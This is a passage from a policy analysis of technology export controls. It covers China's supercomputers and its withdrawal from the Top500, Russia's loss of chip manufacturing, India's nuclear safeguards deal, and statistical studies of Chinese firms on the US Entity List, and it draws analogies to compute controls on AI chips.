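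NUDT developed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace the one Washington had refused to let it buy. *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017) gives its peak as about 2.5 teraflops, compared with 1 for the 2013 Intel chip it displaced. The refused chip would have delivered about 3. HPCwire (2017) reported that the upgrade was about a quarter complete in September 2017, so the refusal seems to have delayed NUDT by one to two years. The new machine, Tianhe-2A, also kept its Intel host processors. NUDT had a head start because, according to WikiChip, the Matrix-2000 was being planned before the ban. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* inferred this in 2015 from NUDT's promise to have the upgrade running within a year.

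The best-known substitute is Sunway TaihuLight, which took first place in June 2016 with 93 petaflops and ran entirely on Chinese-designed processors. An earlier processor from the same family was already running a supercomputer called BlueLight in 2011, so the dates do not support the common claim that TaihuLight proves the Intel ban backfired. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, judged that the embargo had probably not changed TaihuLight's schedule, although it had prompted a more concerted national effort on such chips. He also thought that Tianhe-2, with its Intel upgrade, would have reached about 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. Without the ban, China would probably have had both machines, with the upgraded Tianhe-2 arriving sooner.

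TaihuLight did arithmetic quickly but was slow to move data to its processors. It had slightly less memory than a Japanese machine about a tenth as fast. Scientists still ran demanding simulations on it, and three of these simulations reached the final of the Gordon Bell Prize, supercomputing's main award for applications. China was also open about this domestically produced machine in 2016, publishing enough for Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, to write a detailed description of its processor and network.

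### The silence about the largest machines

The openness ended around 2019. That June, Chinese officials kept a new Sugon supercomputer off the Top500 list. It could exceed 200 petaflops, while the top American machine reached 148.6. Unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post (*China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'*) that Beijing wanted to avoid inflaming the trade dispute. Days after the list came out, the US Commerce Department put Sugon and four other supercomputer developers on the Entity List anyway.

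Two larger machines, TaihuLight's successor OceanLight and NUDT's Tianhe-3, passed an exaflop on Linpack in March 2021, according to The Next Platform, a trade publication whose sources included someone at a Chinese facility. China submitted neither machine to the Top500. No American machine reached an exaflop until 2022. In April 2021 the Commerce Department added seven more organisations to the Entity List, among them the designers of Sunway and Phytium processors and the national centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) gives their work on supercomputers for military users and weapons programmes as the reason.

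| Machine | Running by | Main processors | Linpack speed (petaflops) | In the Top500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | Intel | 34 | Yes |
| TaihuLight | 2016 | Sunway | 93 | Yes |
| Tianhe-2A | 2018 | Intel and Matrix-2000 | 61 | Yes |
| Sugon's machine | 2019 | Unpublished | Unpublished; reportedly capable of over 200 | No |
| OceanLight | 2021 | Sunway | About 1,220, reportedly | No |
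| Tianhe-3 | 2021 | Phytium and Matrix | About 1,300, reportedly; perhaps 1,570 later | No |
| LineShine | 2025 | LX2 | 2,198 | Since June 2026 |

Chinese teams described work on the new machines in papers they entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, and Dongarra told Ling in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* that these papers gave specialists a general idea of the designs. He also said the Chinese had not run the benchmarks, but The Next Platform's sources said they had. *US China Rift Hits Supercomputer Ties* (Woo, 2024) describes academics combing through research papers and questioning Chinese colleagues at conferences to work out which country had the faster machines. American officials considered the answer essential to national security.

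In June 2026, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) announced that a Chinese system new to its list had taken first place with 2.198 exaflops. The machine is in Shenzhen, at one of the centres that Washington placed under export restrictions in 2021. Global Times' *Chinese supercomputer returns to the world’s top spot, sending multiple signals* (2026) describes its chips, storage, network and cooling as entirely domestic. Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, says that Huawei helped design the processor. But Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, notes that nobody has stated who manufactures it or by what process, and he does not name the maker of its high-bandwidth memory. So the Chinese centre has published the machine's speed but not enough information to show how far it depends on foreign suppliers.

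LineShine also seems to have been delayed. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported that the Shenzhen centre expected to have an exascale machine in 2022. Dongarra says hardware development began in 2023, and the machine's TOP500 entry gives 2025 as the year of installation. The centre finished about three years late, though its machine is twice as fast as exascale requires. The 2021 listing may have caused the delay, but so could the pandemic or a decision to build a faster machine.

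### Whether the controls caused the silence

The Intel refusal did not directly stop China from submitting machines. China submitted TaihuLight the following year, and NUDT submitted Tianhe-2A despite having been on the Entity List since 2015. The later listings also cannot have caused secrecy that began before them. Officials had already held back Sugon's machine when Washington listed the company. The Next Platform's contact was already complaining in April 2021 that the world would not recognise the engineers' work, which suggests that someone had decided on secrecy by then, perhaps before the benchmark runs in March.

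Fear of further controls could still explain all of this, since by 2019 Chinese engineers had seen what happened to Tianhe-2 and Huawei. The South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* (2022) quotes a Chinese scientist involved in the work, who said submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions with the United States. It also quotes a Global Times commentary warning that companies that excel on the list may be blacklisted. Dongarra gave Ling a similar explanation, but as speculation. None of this is strong evidence, because the scientist is anonymous and the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, has an interest in blaming Washington.

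Chinese programmes also risked losing foreign suppliers. Phytium, one of the seven organisations listed in 2021, designed its processors in China but had TSMC make them, and TSMC stopped taking its orders after the listing. A programme that relies on a foreign manufacturer has good reason not to publicise its work. This motive should weaken once China no longer depends on foreign suppliers.

China's reasons may also have had little to do with export controls. The Next Platform's sources suspected that China did not want to take first place and then lose it within months to Frontier, an American machine then near completion. A government that uses supercomputers to design weapons may prefer secrecy in any case.

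By June 2026 the controls were much tighter than in 2019, yet China put its fastest machine, LineShine, at the top of the list. The Shenzhen centre, already on the Entity List, may have had little left to lose by publishing. Or Beijing may publish when it wants to show that the controls have failed, and Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) promptly argued that they had. On either reading, the earlier silence was a choice that a government could reverse, and substitution made silence possible but did not force it. The controls probably contributed to the silence, mainly by making disclosure look dangerous, but the evidence does not show that China would have stayed open without them.

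China's withdrawal from the Top500 list extended beyond its largest supercomputers. It had 173 machines on the list in mid-2022 and only 18 in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Older machines drop off as faster ones arrive, and few new Chinese entries replaced them. But the list never covered all AI computing. China Money Network's *China’s LineShine Surpasses El Capitan in Global Supercomputer Rankings* (2026) cites Andrew Rohl, an Australian specialist, who says many powerful American AI systems are also missing because their owners consider them sensitive or see no commercial benefit in entering. China's withdrawal therefore deprived outsiders of information it had volunteered about scientific machines. Nobody had been inspecting those machines, and the list could not have shown what they were computing.

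### Russian processors after 2022

Russia shows how a programme can fail when it has designers but no modern factory. Before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, two Russian companies, MCST and Baikal Electronics, designed processors for government offices and state firms, and TSMC made them at 28 or 16 nanometres. Even then, the state bank Sberbank had tested MCST's Elbrus servers and found them far short of its needs. TSMC stopped supplying Russia within weeks of the invasion. No Russian factory could make the processors as designed, because the most advanced one, Mikron, made chips at about 90 nanometres, which the leading manufacturers had reached in the early 2000s.

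Russian buyers turned mainly to Western chips, which traders shipped through Hong Kong, Turkey and other places. Researchers could follow part of this trade in customs records, but the middlemen often hid the final user. Smuggling thus made it harder to see where the chips went, even though Russia had not managed to replace Western chips.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Counting these cases cannot show whether denial usually backfires or usually works, because they are not a random sample. A government that builds a supercomputer after being refused one publicizes it for decades. A government that tries and fails has good reason to keep quiet, and one that does without the product leaves almost no record.

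The historical record can overstate how often embargoed countries develop substitutes if successes are remembered better than failures. Suppose that 100 embargoes provoke attempts at substitution and 20 succeed. If historians remember all 20 successes but only 5 of the 80 failures, the success rate will appear to be 80 percent instead of 20. Defenders of controls can introduce the opposite bias by choosing the Soviet Union as their example. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) draws on nuclear, space, defence and computing cases to argue that countries such as India can turn denial into a long-term advantage. States spend heavily on a few prestigious projects in those fields, so the cases are a poor guide to products that must sell in volume.

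The choice of targets creates a second bias. The United States refuses advanced processors to the countries it thinks could use them best, and these are often the countries already developing their own. Both BlueLight's processor and the Matrix-2000 project existed before the 2015 refusal, so an analysis that starts in 2015 will credit the embargo with work that was already under way. TaihuLight, OceanLight and LineShine also shouldn't be counted as three independent successes, because the same state paid for all of them.

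Tianhe-3 shows that a country under export controls can build one of the world's fastest supercomputers and keep its speed undisclosed for years, but such cases don't show how often this happens.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Organisation mattered in nearly every case. India gave one small centre a deadline and a single task, while Soviet planners never managed to spread the knowledge of a few good institutes. Levin and colleagues think China is better than the Soviet Union at absorbing technology but has similar organisational problems, whereas *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that Chinese firms successfully absorb and improve on what they obtain. China's series of supercomputers supports the latter view, at least for projects the state can direct centrally. AI chips depend more on competition between companies, and China again looks stronger than the Soviet Union did,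 because its chip designers have private customers who complain and can switch suppliers.

The size of the home market hardly mattered for supercomputers, since one state customer paid for each machine. It matters much more for AI chips, whose designers must recover the cost of a new generation every year or two. Russia's market was too small to cover those costs, but China's is probably large enough, which is its clearest advantage over the earlier embargo targets.

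Access to tools suggests the opposite. Encryption needed only an ordinary computer, and PARAM's builders bought their chips. Russia lost its manufacturer and had no replacement. China is somewhere in between, with capable factories but no EUV machines. Morgan describes the Chinese exascale machines of 2021 as hot, bulky and presumably expensive, because their designers had to use older manufacturing processes. A government can accept those drawbacks for one machine that helps design nuclear weapons, but a company that needs hundreds of thousands of chips and must pay for their electricity will find them much harder to accept.

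LineShine, the fastest computer on the Top500, has about 45,000 processors. Its theoretical peak at the 16-bit precision common in AI work is about 11 exaflops, equal to some 11,000 H100s, or about a ninth of the 100,000-chip cluster that Harithas thinks China can assemble. LineShine shows that Chinese engineers can design a good processor and connect a great many of them, but not that Chinese factories can make enough.

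Complex products also take longer to replace. A programmer could write strong encryption alone, but Thales Alenia Space, with Europe's space industry behind it, failed to keep every controlled American part out of its satellites. An AI chip needs a good processor, memory, packaging and software that developers will accept, and a shortage of any one holds back the rest. Goswami adds that denial works best when several countries jointly control a supply chain and the target has no other partners. Those conditions fit EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory better than they fit satellites or encryption, so Chinese substitutes for the first two should take longer to develop than most of the well-known successful substitutes did.

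## Nuclear export controls and the programmes outside inspection

Most of the embargoes on computers and satellites only withheld goods. Nuclear suppliers also offered to sell a country reactors and fuel if it let international inspectors check that it was not using them for weapons. Several states refused and built what they needed outside this arrangement, so nuclear history is the main record of supply controls and inspection operating together.

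### Supply in exchange for safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. A country declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors measure the material to check whether any is missing. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants can make highly enriched uranium, and ordinary power reactors produce some plutonium, so a civilian nuclear industry takes a country part of the way to a weapon.

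The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five states that already had nuclear weapons, including China, keep them. All other members give up such weapons, gain access to peaceful technology and accept "comprehensive" safeguards. Squassoni (2008), in *Frequently Asked Questions about India and Nuclear Trade*, explains that an older type of agreement covers only particular items. If a country replaces an imported reactor with one it builds itself, safeguards attached to imports do not apply to the new reactor, but comprehensive safeguards do.

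India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India's 1974 test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later made comprehensive safeguards a condition of sale to every state except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. According to Ramachandran's *Indo-US Nuclear Agreement and IAEA Safeguards*, the condition applied even to a complete power station supplied by a foreign company.

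### India's reactors outside inspection

India's first bomb used imported technology. Canada supplied the design of the CIRUS research reactor, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied its heavy water, a liquid that lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. India promised both governments that it would use these only for peaceful purposes, but IAEA inspectors had no right to check. In May 1974, India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called the explosion peaceful. Canada and the United States knew what they had supplied, but that knowledge did not enable them to prevent the test.

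Canada then ended its cooperation, and for 34 years India had little access to foreign nuclear technology, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. But France, China and Russia sold fuel at various times for two American reactors at Tarapur, and in 1988 Russia agreed to build two large reactors at Kudankulam. Otherwise, India developed its own version of the Canadian power reactor, a type it had chosen in 1964, ten years before the test, because Indian industry could make the parts. The Arms Control Association writes that isolation "reinforced" India's preference for self-reliance, and that seems more accurate than "caused". Much the same could be said of China's chip policy, which also predates the chip export controls.

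Until the mid-1990s India's reactors produced a smaller share of their maximum output than almost any others in the world. That share then rose from 60 percent in 1995 to 85 percent in 2001–02, while the embargo was still in force. The reactors were also small. In 2006 India's 15 reactors had a total capacity of about 3 gigawatts, less than half that of China's nine.

Weiss, in *India and the NPT*, concludes that the cut-offs significantly slowed the growth of nuclear power in India. India's slow progress after they ended suggests that they were not the only cause. In 2009, with trade open again, India's nuclear operator aimed for 60 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, but by October 2026 the country had 24 reactors with 7.9 gigawatts, according to World Nuclear Association's *India*. A 2010 Indian law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident had kept Western reactor makers away, and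 projects ran years late.

India's weapons programme needed much less than its power programme, which required many reactors and a steady supply of fuel. A bomb takes a few kilograms of plutonium, and India could make that in CIRUS and in Dhruva, a larger research reactor that it built itself and started in 1985. The World Nuclear Association cites an estimate that India may have accumulated enough for a hundred warheads. The embargo therefore limited electricity generation much more than the military use that had prompted it. China's supercomputers followed a similar pattern, because the state could pay for a few expensive machines whatever the suppliers did.

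### What each side conceded in 2008

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen nuclear trade. *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs in 2006, set out which facilities India would open to inspectors. It reported 22 power reactors in operation or under construction. Inspectors had access to four of them, all of foreign origin, and to none of the 16 that India had designed and built.

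| Power reactors, operating or under construction in 2006 | Number | Inspected in 2006 | To be inspected by 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Canadian types at Tarapur and Rajasthan | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Russian, at Kudankulam (unfinished) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Home-built, offered by India | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Home-built, kept out by India | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 4 | 14 |

India kept to the plan to raise the inspected share of its reactor capacity from 19 to 65 percent. In 2017 the 14 inspected reactors had a capacity of 4,380 megawatts, 65 percent of the total, and the other eight had 2,400. India also shut CIRUS at the end of 2010, said it would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and later ratified an Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens inspectors' access.

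In return, the United States changed its own law, promised to help India obtain and stockpile fuel, and persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India in September 2008. India could now import nuclear supplies while keeping its weapons, which the suppliers had refused to allow for decades. It kept inspectors out of two fast breeder reactors, a type that can make more plutonium than it consumes. India will also decide which future reactors are civilian and therefore open to inspection.

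The two sides never fully settled whether the inspections are permanent. India's plan promised safeguards "in perpetuity". But the preamble of the agreement, published by the IAEA, calls access to foreign fuel an "essential basis" of India's consent and allows "corrective measures" if the fuel stops. Squassoni takes this to mean that India could withdraw its home-built reactors from inspection, for instance if suppliers cut it off after another nuclear test. *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet* (2008), an Indian critique, reads the agreement as binding India forever, even if the fuel stops. It also complains that India opened 35 facilities to inspection when the five recognised nuclear powers had together offered 11.

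Carlson (2018), in *India's Nuclear Safeguards*, objects that the arrangement leaves a "grey zone" between civilian and military material that nobody verifies. Robertson and Carlson (2016), in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, point out that India may use inspected items to produce material that escapes inspection, and urge it to give up that option. Imported fuel for 14 reactors also leaves more Indian uranium for other uses. In April 2026, the larger of the two excluded breeder reactors sustained a chain reaction for the first time, according to Khaleej Times' *India says it will surge nuclear energy capacity by more than 1,000%*.

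The figure of 65 percent is a poor guide to what the inspections achieve, because the plutonium for India's weapons came mainly from research reactors that the figure leaves out. Similarly, if inspectors could see 65 percent of a country's AI chips, the remaining 35 percent might still be enough to train a frontier model.

Still, the agreement brought inspectors into eight home-built reactors that had never been inspected. India accepted this because it needed uranium. Its reactors cut their output between 2008 and 2010 for lack of fuel, and in 2017 the inspected ones were running on imported fuel. An independent programme can therefore come partly under inspection decades later if its owner still wants something from abroad.

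### Covert programmes and abandoned ones

Pakistan, also outside the treaty, enriched uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas at high speed to separate the two main kinds of uranium atom. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and Pakistan bought parts through a network of foreign suppliers. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

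Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared, but it pursued a weapons programme elsewhere. Outsiders learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Suppliers then tightened their controls, and the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the weakness that Iraq exploited.

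American pressure ended programmes in two allies, South Korea and Taiwan. In the mid-1970s South Korea wanted to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and the United States pressed both governments until they dropped the sale. Taiwan gave way to similar pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988, when it shut a research reactor after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States. Both allies depended on the United States for their defence as well as for nuclear supplies, which gave it leverage that it does not have over China.

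Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, weeks after Western governments stopped a ship taking centrifuge parts there. By then American and British intelligence had been following Khan's deliveries to Libya for about three years, according to the political scientist Montgomery in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. But Libya had few people who could have made the centrifuges work, and Montgomery thinks it may have wanted the programme mainly as a bargaining chip. The controls probably ended an effort that was already failing.

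Defenders of nuclear controls often point to how few states have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more might acquire it within a decade, and today nine states have it. But Knox and Squassoni (2021) recall that in the same year the Defense Department predicted only eight new nuclear states, for a total of 12. The regime looks modestly useful, rather than triumphant, when judged by the department's forecast instead of Kennedy's. Neither forecast shows what would have happened without controls, and states had other reasons not to seek the bomb.

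### Kemp's argument and the reply

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT who once advised the State Department, thinks these other reasons now matter most. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state can build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials, and that a small plant is very hard to detect. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, including interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in a sympathetic account, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, that 13 of the 20 succeeded without outside help.

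Kemp says, in a passage quoted by Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static" while the abilities of states have grown. Access to technology was a barrier in the 1950s, but that barrier broke down during the 1970s and 1980s. He does not want to abolish the controls, and he grants that they hinder high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb and can add to the troubles of a badly organised state. His examples of such states, in MIT News' *3 Questions*, are Libya and possibly Iraq. But he would put more effort into addressing the security fears and the desire for status that make governments want the weapon. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but never built a bomb.

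Carnegie Endowment (2010), summarising its event with Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who had both written books on nuclear supply, reported that countries seeking nuclear weapons rarely develop programmes by themselves. This is compatible with Kemp's claim because the two concern different groups. Kemp counts countries that developed centrifuges, many of them rich and uninterested in weapons, while Kroenig and Albright studied countries that wanted weapons but often lacked the engineers. Kemp's group is the better guide to the ability of a country with both strong industry and a strong motive, such as China.

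Montgomery's reply is more relevant to compute controls. He argues that Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons when it should have sped it up. The stolen plans were incomplete and described a complicated centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned. They also lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot write down. Pakistan needed six years to complete its design, by Kemp's own estimate, while countries that developed a simple centrifuge themselves took two on average. Because the network's customers all needed the same parts, intelligence agencies could also identify them by following the orders. What the agencies learned about the centrifuges later helped in sabotaging Iran's.

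Montgomery argues persuasively that imports made these programmes easier to detect, and on this point the nuclear record supports the critics of compute controls. Foreign purchases exposed the Libyan and Iranian programmes, while North Korea moved quickly to making its own parts. By 2013 Kemp and a colleague, Joshua Pollack, believed that export controls and sanctions against North Korea had probably reached the limit of their usefulness. AFP's *US think tank disputes NKorea nuclear progress report* (2013) describes a rebuttal by the Institute for Science and International Security, which cited support from China as evidence that North Korea was not beyond control. Montgomery asks, without settling the question, whether exporting a technology might bring leverage and monitoring, and discourage the buyer from making its own.

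His evidence is less persuasive for the claim that controls delayed programmes by years. The comparison of six years with two shows that working from a bad foreign design can take longer than starting from scratch, which would be true with or without export controls. The better evidence for delay is indirect. Controls forced Pakistan, Libya and Iran into a black market with poor goods and no instructors, and Jenkins, summarising Kemp, agrees that states which must develop centrifuges alone spend time finding and fixing faults. The delay was probably real, but nobody can measure it reliably, since these governments were also badly organised and at times unsure what they wanted.

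### How far the analogy with AI chips holds

Compute controls have an advantage over nuclear controls because AI chips have fewer suppliers. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. A few governments can therefore withhold AI chips more completely than they ever withheld nuclear equipment, but the advantage at each step lasts only until a Chinese company masters it. Goswami places nuclear technology among the technologies where denial works best, yet India still built both reactors and bombs.

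Nuclear technology and AI chips differ most in what buyers must keep buying. Tarapur's first reactor joined the grid in 1969 and restarted in December 2025 after a refurbishment. It has needed fuel all that time, and India bargained for that fuel. An AI chip needs no fuel from its maker, so a seller has little hold over chips already delivered. However, chips fall behind within a few years, and a developer who wants to stay at the frontier must keep buying new ones. Kemp's argument depends on a fixed target, since a 1960s centrifuge still makes material for a bomb, whereas the AI frontier keeps moving.

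Yet much depends on what an agreement would be meant to prevent. If the danger is having the most capable model in the world, controls can remain effective because that standard keeps rising. But if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, better chips and more efficient software will bring it within reach of more and more developers, making AI more like the centrifuges Kemp describes.

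Civilian demand is far larger for AI chips than for nuclear technology. Nuclear industries have few customers, most of them governments or utilities, and the embargo left India's industry with one buyer and small reactors. A Chinese chipmaker has many private customers, so denying China foreign chips creates a much stronger commercial rival. The same demand gives suppliers something to offer, as India's need for electricity did. It also makes civilian and military uses harder to separate. India and its critics still disagree about which of its reactors are civilian, and a single data centre can switch between commercial and military work within a day.

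In physical traces, AI has the edge on size but not on content. Kemp worries about centrifuge plants small enough to escape notice. Belfield expects the data centre for a leading training run in 2030 to draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, which nobody could easily overlook. But nuclear material carries evidence of its own history. North Korea once gave American officials samples of aluminium tube, Montgomery notes, and they had highly enriched uranium on them. A chip that has finished a computation carries no such residue, so an inspector who finds a data centre still has to learn what it has been doing. (Proposed methods for that are a subject of their own.)

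In October 2022, the United States did not offer China chips in exchange for oversight, because its aim was denial. The H200 conditions of 2026 come somewhat closer to such a bargain, because they make chip sales conditional on information about remote users. But they apply to the imported chips, as the older safeguards applied to imported reactors, and provide no information about Huawei's output. Belfield and others have proposed a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only countries that accept oversight could import advanced chips.

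India accepted its nuclear deal because it was short of uranium and could not easily find more at home. China is short of advanced chips, but it is trying to end the shortage, and Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200. As China's chip industry improves, an offer of foreign chips will be worth less to it. India was also the weaker party, and it accepted inspections on terms that the United States did not have to accept for its own reactors. China is one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Together, those five opened only 11 facilities to inspectors, which is a less encouraging precedent for inspecting Chinese data centres than India's 14 reactors.

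## Statistical studies of Chinese firms under US controls

There are too few famous embargoes to calculate a rate, but many thousands of Chinese companies file accounts, customs declarations and patent applications, so economists can compare firms affected by American controls with similar firms that were not. The results conflict. In one careful study, a control raised affected firms' research spending by half, and in another, a control cut their patents by a tenth. Both could be right, because the studies cover different controls, years and firms.

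### Comparing two groups before and after

Comparing one firm before and after a control is a poor test of the control's effect, as Huawei illustrates. Its research spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before Washington added it to the Entity List, to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to figures in Hayakawa and Yang (2025), *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*. But spending had already been growing by about 19 percent a year from 2015 to 2018, faster than the roughly 12 percent a year that followed, so the rise can't simply be read as a reaction to the listing.

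Economists therefore add a second group of firms and compare the two changes, a method called difference-in-differences. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Average research spending (million yuan) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that lost a foreign supplier | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Similar firms that did not | 8 | 12 | +4 |

The estimated effect is (16 − 10) − (12 − 8) = 2 million yuan. The other 4 million is growth the affected firms would presumably have had anyway.

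That "presumably" is the method's main assumption, which economists call parallel trends. If the affected firms belonged to a booming industry and would have reached 17 million without the control, then the control lowered their spending by 1 million, and the method's estimate has the wrong sign. Researchers check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but the groups could still have diverged later for other reasons.

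The method also cannot detect a reaction that both groups share. If fear of being next led every Chinese firm to spend another 3 million on research, the 3 million would appear in both rows and cancel out. An estimate of zero is therefore compatible with a nationwide surge in research spending, a possibility that Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge. This matters because many critics of the controls claim that the prospect of a cut-off changed the behaviour of Chinese firms in general.

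### The 2007 rule on military uses

The best comparison group comes from a rule that American officials narrowed before they issued it. In July 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to require licences for certain goods in 77 trade categories if the exporter knew they were for military use in China. After companies objected, officials weighed each product's military value, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold it, and dropped 18 categories. The rule took effect for the remaining 59 in June 2007.

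Liu and colleagues compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 categories with manufacturers that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. Their sample covers about 10,400 firms from 2000 to 2013. Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap.

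The affected firms' research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Applications in fields related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 percent. These increases were from a low base. Only 12 percent of the firms had applied for any patent in a typical year before 2007, and the rule raised that share by 2.8 percentage points. Most of the additional patents were in fields unrelated to the controlled goods. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that firms adapted in several ways instead of simply copying what they could no longer buy. Meanwhile, the firms' sales fell by about 3 percent and their capital by about 6 percent.

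The increase in patents related to the controlled goods deserves more confidence than the better-known 49 percent, because it was the only result that held up in the original analysis and both of the team's checks. The team first paired each affected firm with an unaffected one of similar size, growth and research history. Total patents still rose, but the increase in research spending was small enough to be chance. They then reweighted the comparison firms so that their past matched that of the affected firms, and found that the increase in research spending held up but the rise in total patents did not.

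Copying probably doesn't explain the increase. Since 2008 Chinese law has barred patents on anything already publicly known anywhere in the world, and the number of patents granted to the affected firms rose too. Differences between industries are a harder objection to answer. The controlled categories included telecommunications equipment and machine tools, while the dropped ones included textile machinery and laboratory instruments. Chinese firms in the first set of industries may have been about to do more research even without the controls. The pairing exercise allows for separate industry trends, which is another reason to prefer the results that held up in it.

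### Firms on the Entity List

Since 2018 the United States has relied much more on the Entity List, which restricts named organisations instead of named goods. The World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) identified 182 blacklisted Chinese firms in an international patent database. For its main analysis, it matched each of those blacklisted between 2013 and 2019 to a firm in the same sector with a similar patent history.

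Blacklisting reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 percent. Weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it raises the estimated loss to 14.0 percent, so quality fell as well as quantity. A newer estimator, designed for firms that enter the list in different years, gives a loss in applications of about 24 percent, which makes the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

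After blacklisting, patent applications fell by about 19 percent at firms with earlier American co-inventors and rose by about 56 percent at firms without them. The rise came largely from firms that filed in years when they might otherwise have filed nothing. Among firms that filed in a given year, applications fell by about 16 percent at those with American partners and showed no clear change at those without. Firms also worked less with American inventors after being blacklisted. These results fit the prediction of Ma, Wang and Zhu's trade model that a control does more damage when it cuts off know-how than when it cuts off goods.

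Cao and colleagues found almost no fall in total patent applications among blacklisted firms in the top tenth of their industry by accumulated patents. These firms, which presumably worry Washington most, had the smallest decline.

The damage from losing American partners may also be shrinking. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to earlier research papers. American papers accounted for 32 percent of the matches in 2000 and 17 percent in 2025, while the Chinese share rose from 1 to 26 percent. By 2025 Chinese papers were also ahead in semiconductors and AI. A change this large is hard to dismiss, although a shared phrase does not prove that an inventor learned from a paper. Chen and Esposito add that when the two countries develop technology separately, each has fewer chances to monitor the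 other. Joint research is thus a minor source of visibility, and the Entity List reduces it.

### Spending, subsidies and size

Patents appear months or years after the research behind them, so Hayakawa and Yang looked at spending instead. They followed manufacturing and information technology firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2015 to 2022, and matched those that the US government blacklisted from 2018 on with similar firms that it did not. Research spending did not clearly change in the year of blacklisting or the year after. Total assets fell by about 6 percent, although that result disappeared under another estimator. Government subsidies rose by about 23 percent, mainly at firms for which US officials would refuse licences by default. Firms that still had a chance of a licence built up inventories instead.

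Several other teams report that blacklisted firms do more research. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that research spending relative to firm size rose by 16.6 percent the following year. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, found more innovation at blacklisted firms and elsewhere in their industries. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (2025) reports that patents and research spending both increased at publicly traded companies between 2017 and 2022.

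Hayakawa and Yang object that research intensity, the ratio of research spending to assets, can rise because a firm has shrunk. If a firm with assets of 1,000 and research spending of 50 loses 6 percent of its assets and spends the same on research, its research intensity rises from 5 to about 5.3 percent, an increase of about 6 percent. A fall in assets of that size would explain only part of the rise that Hu and colleagues report, but a large enough fall would explain all of it.

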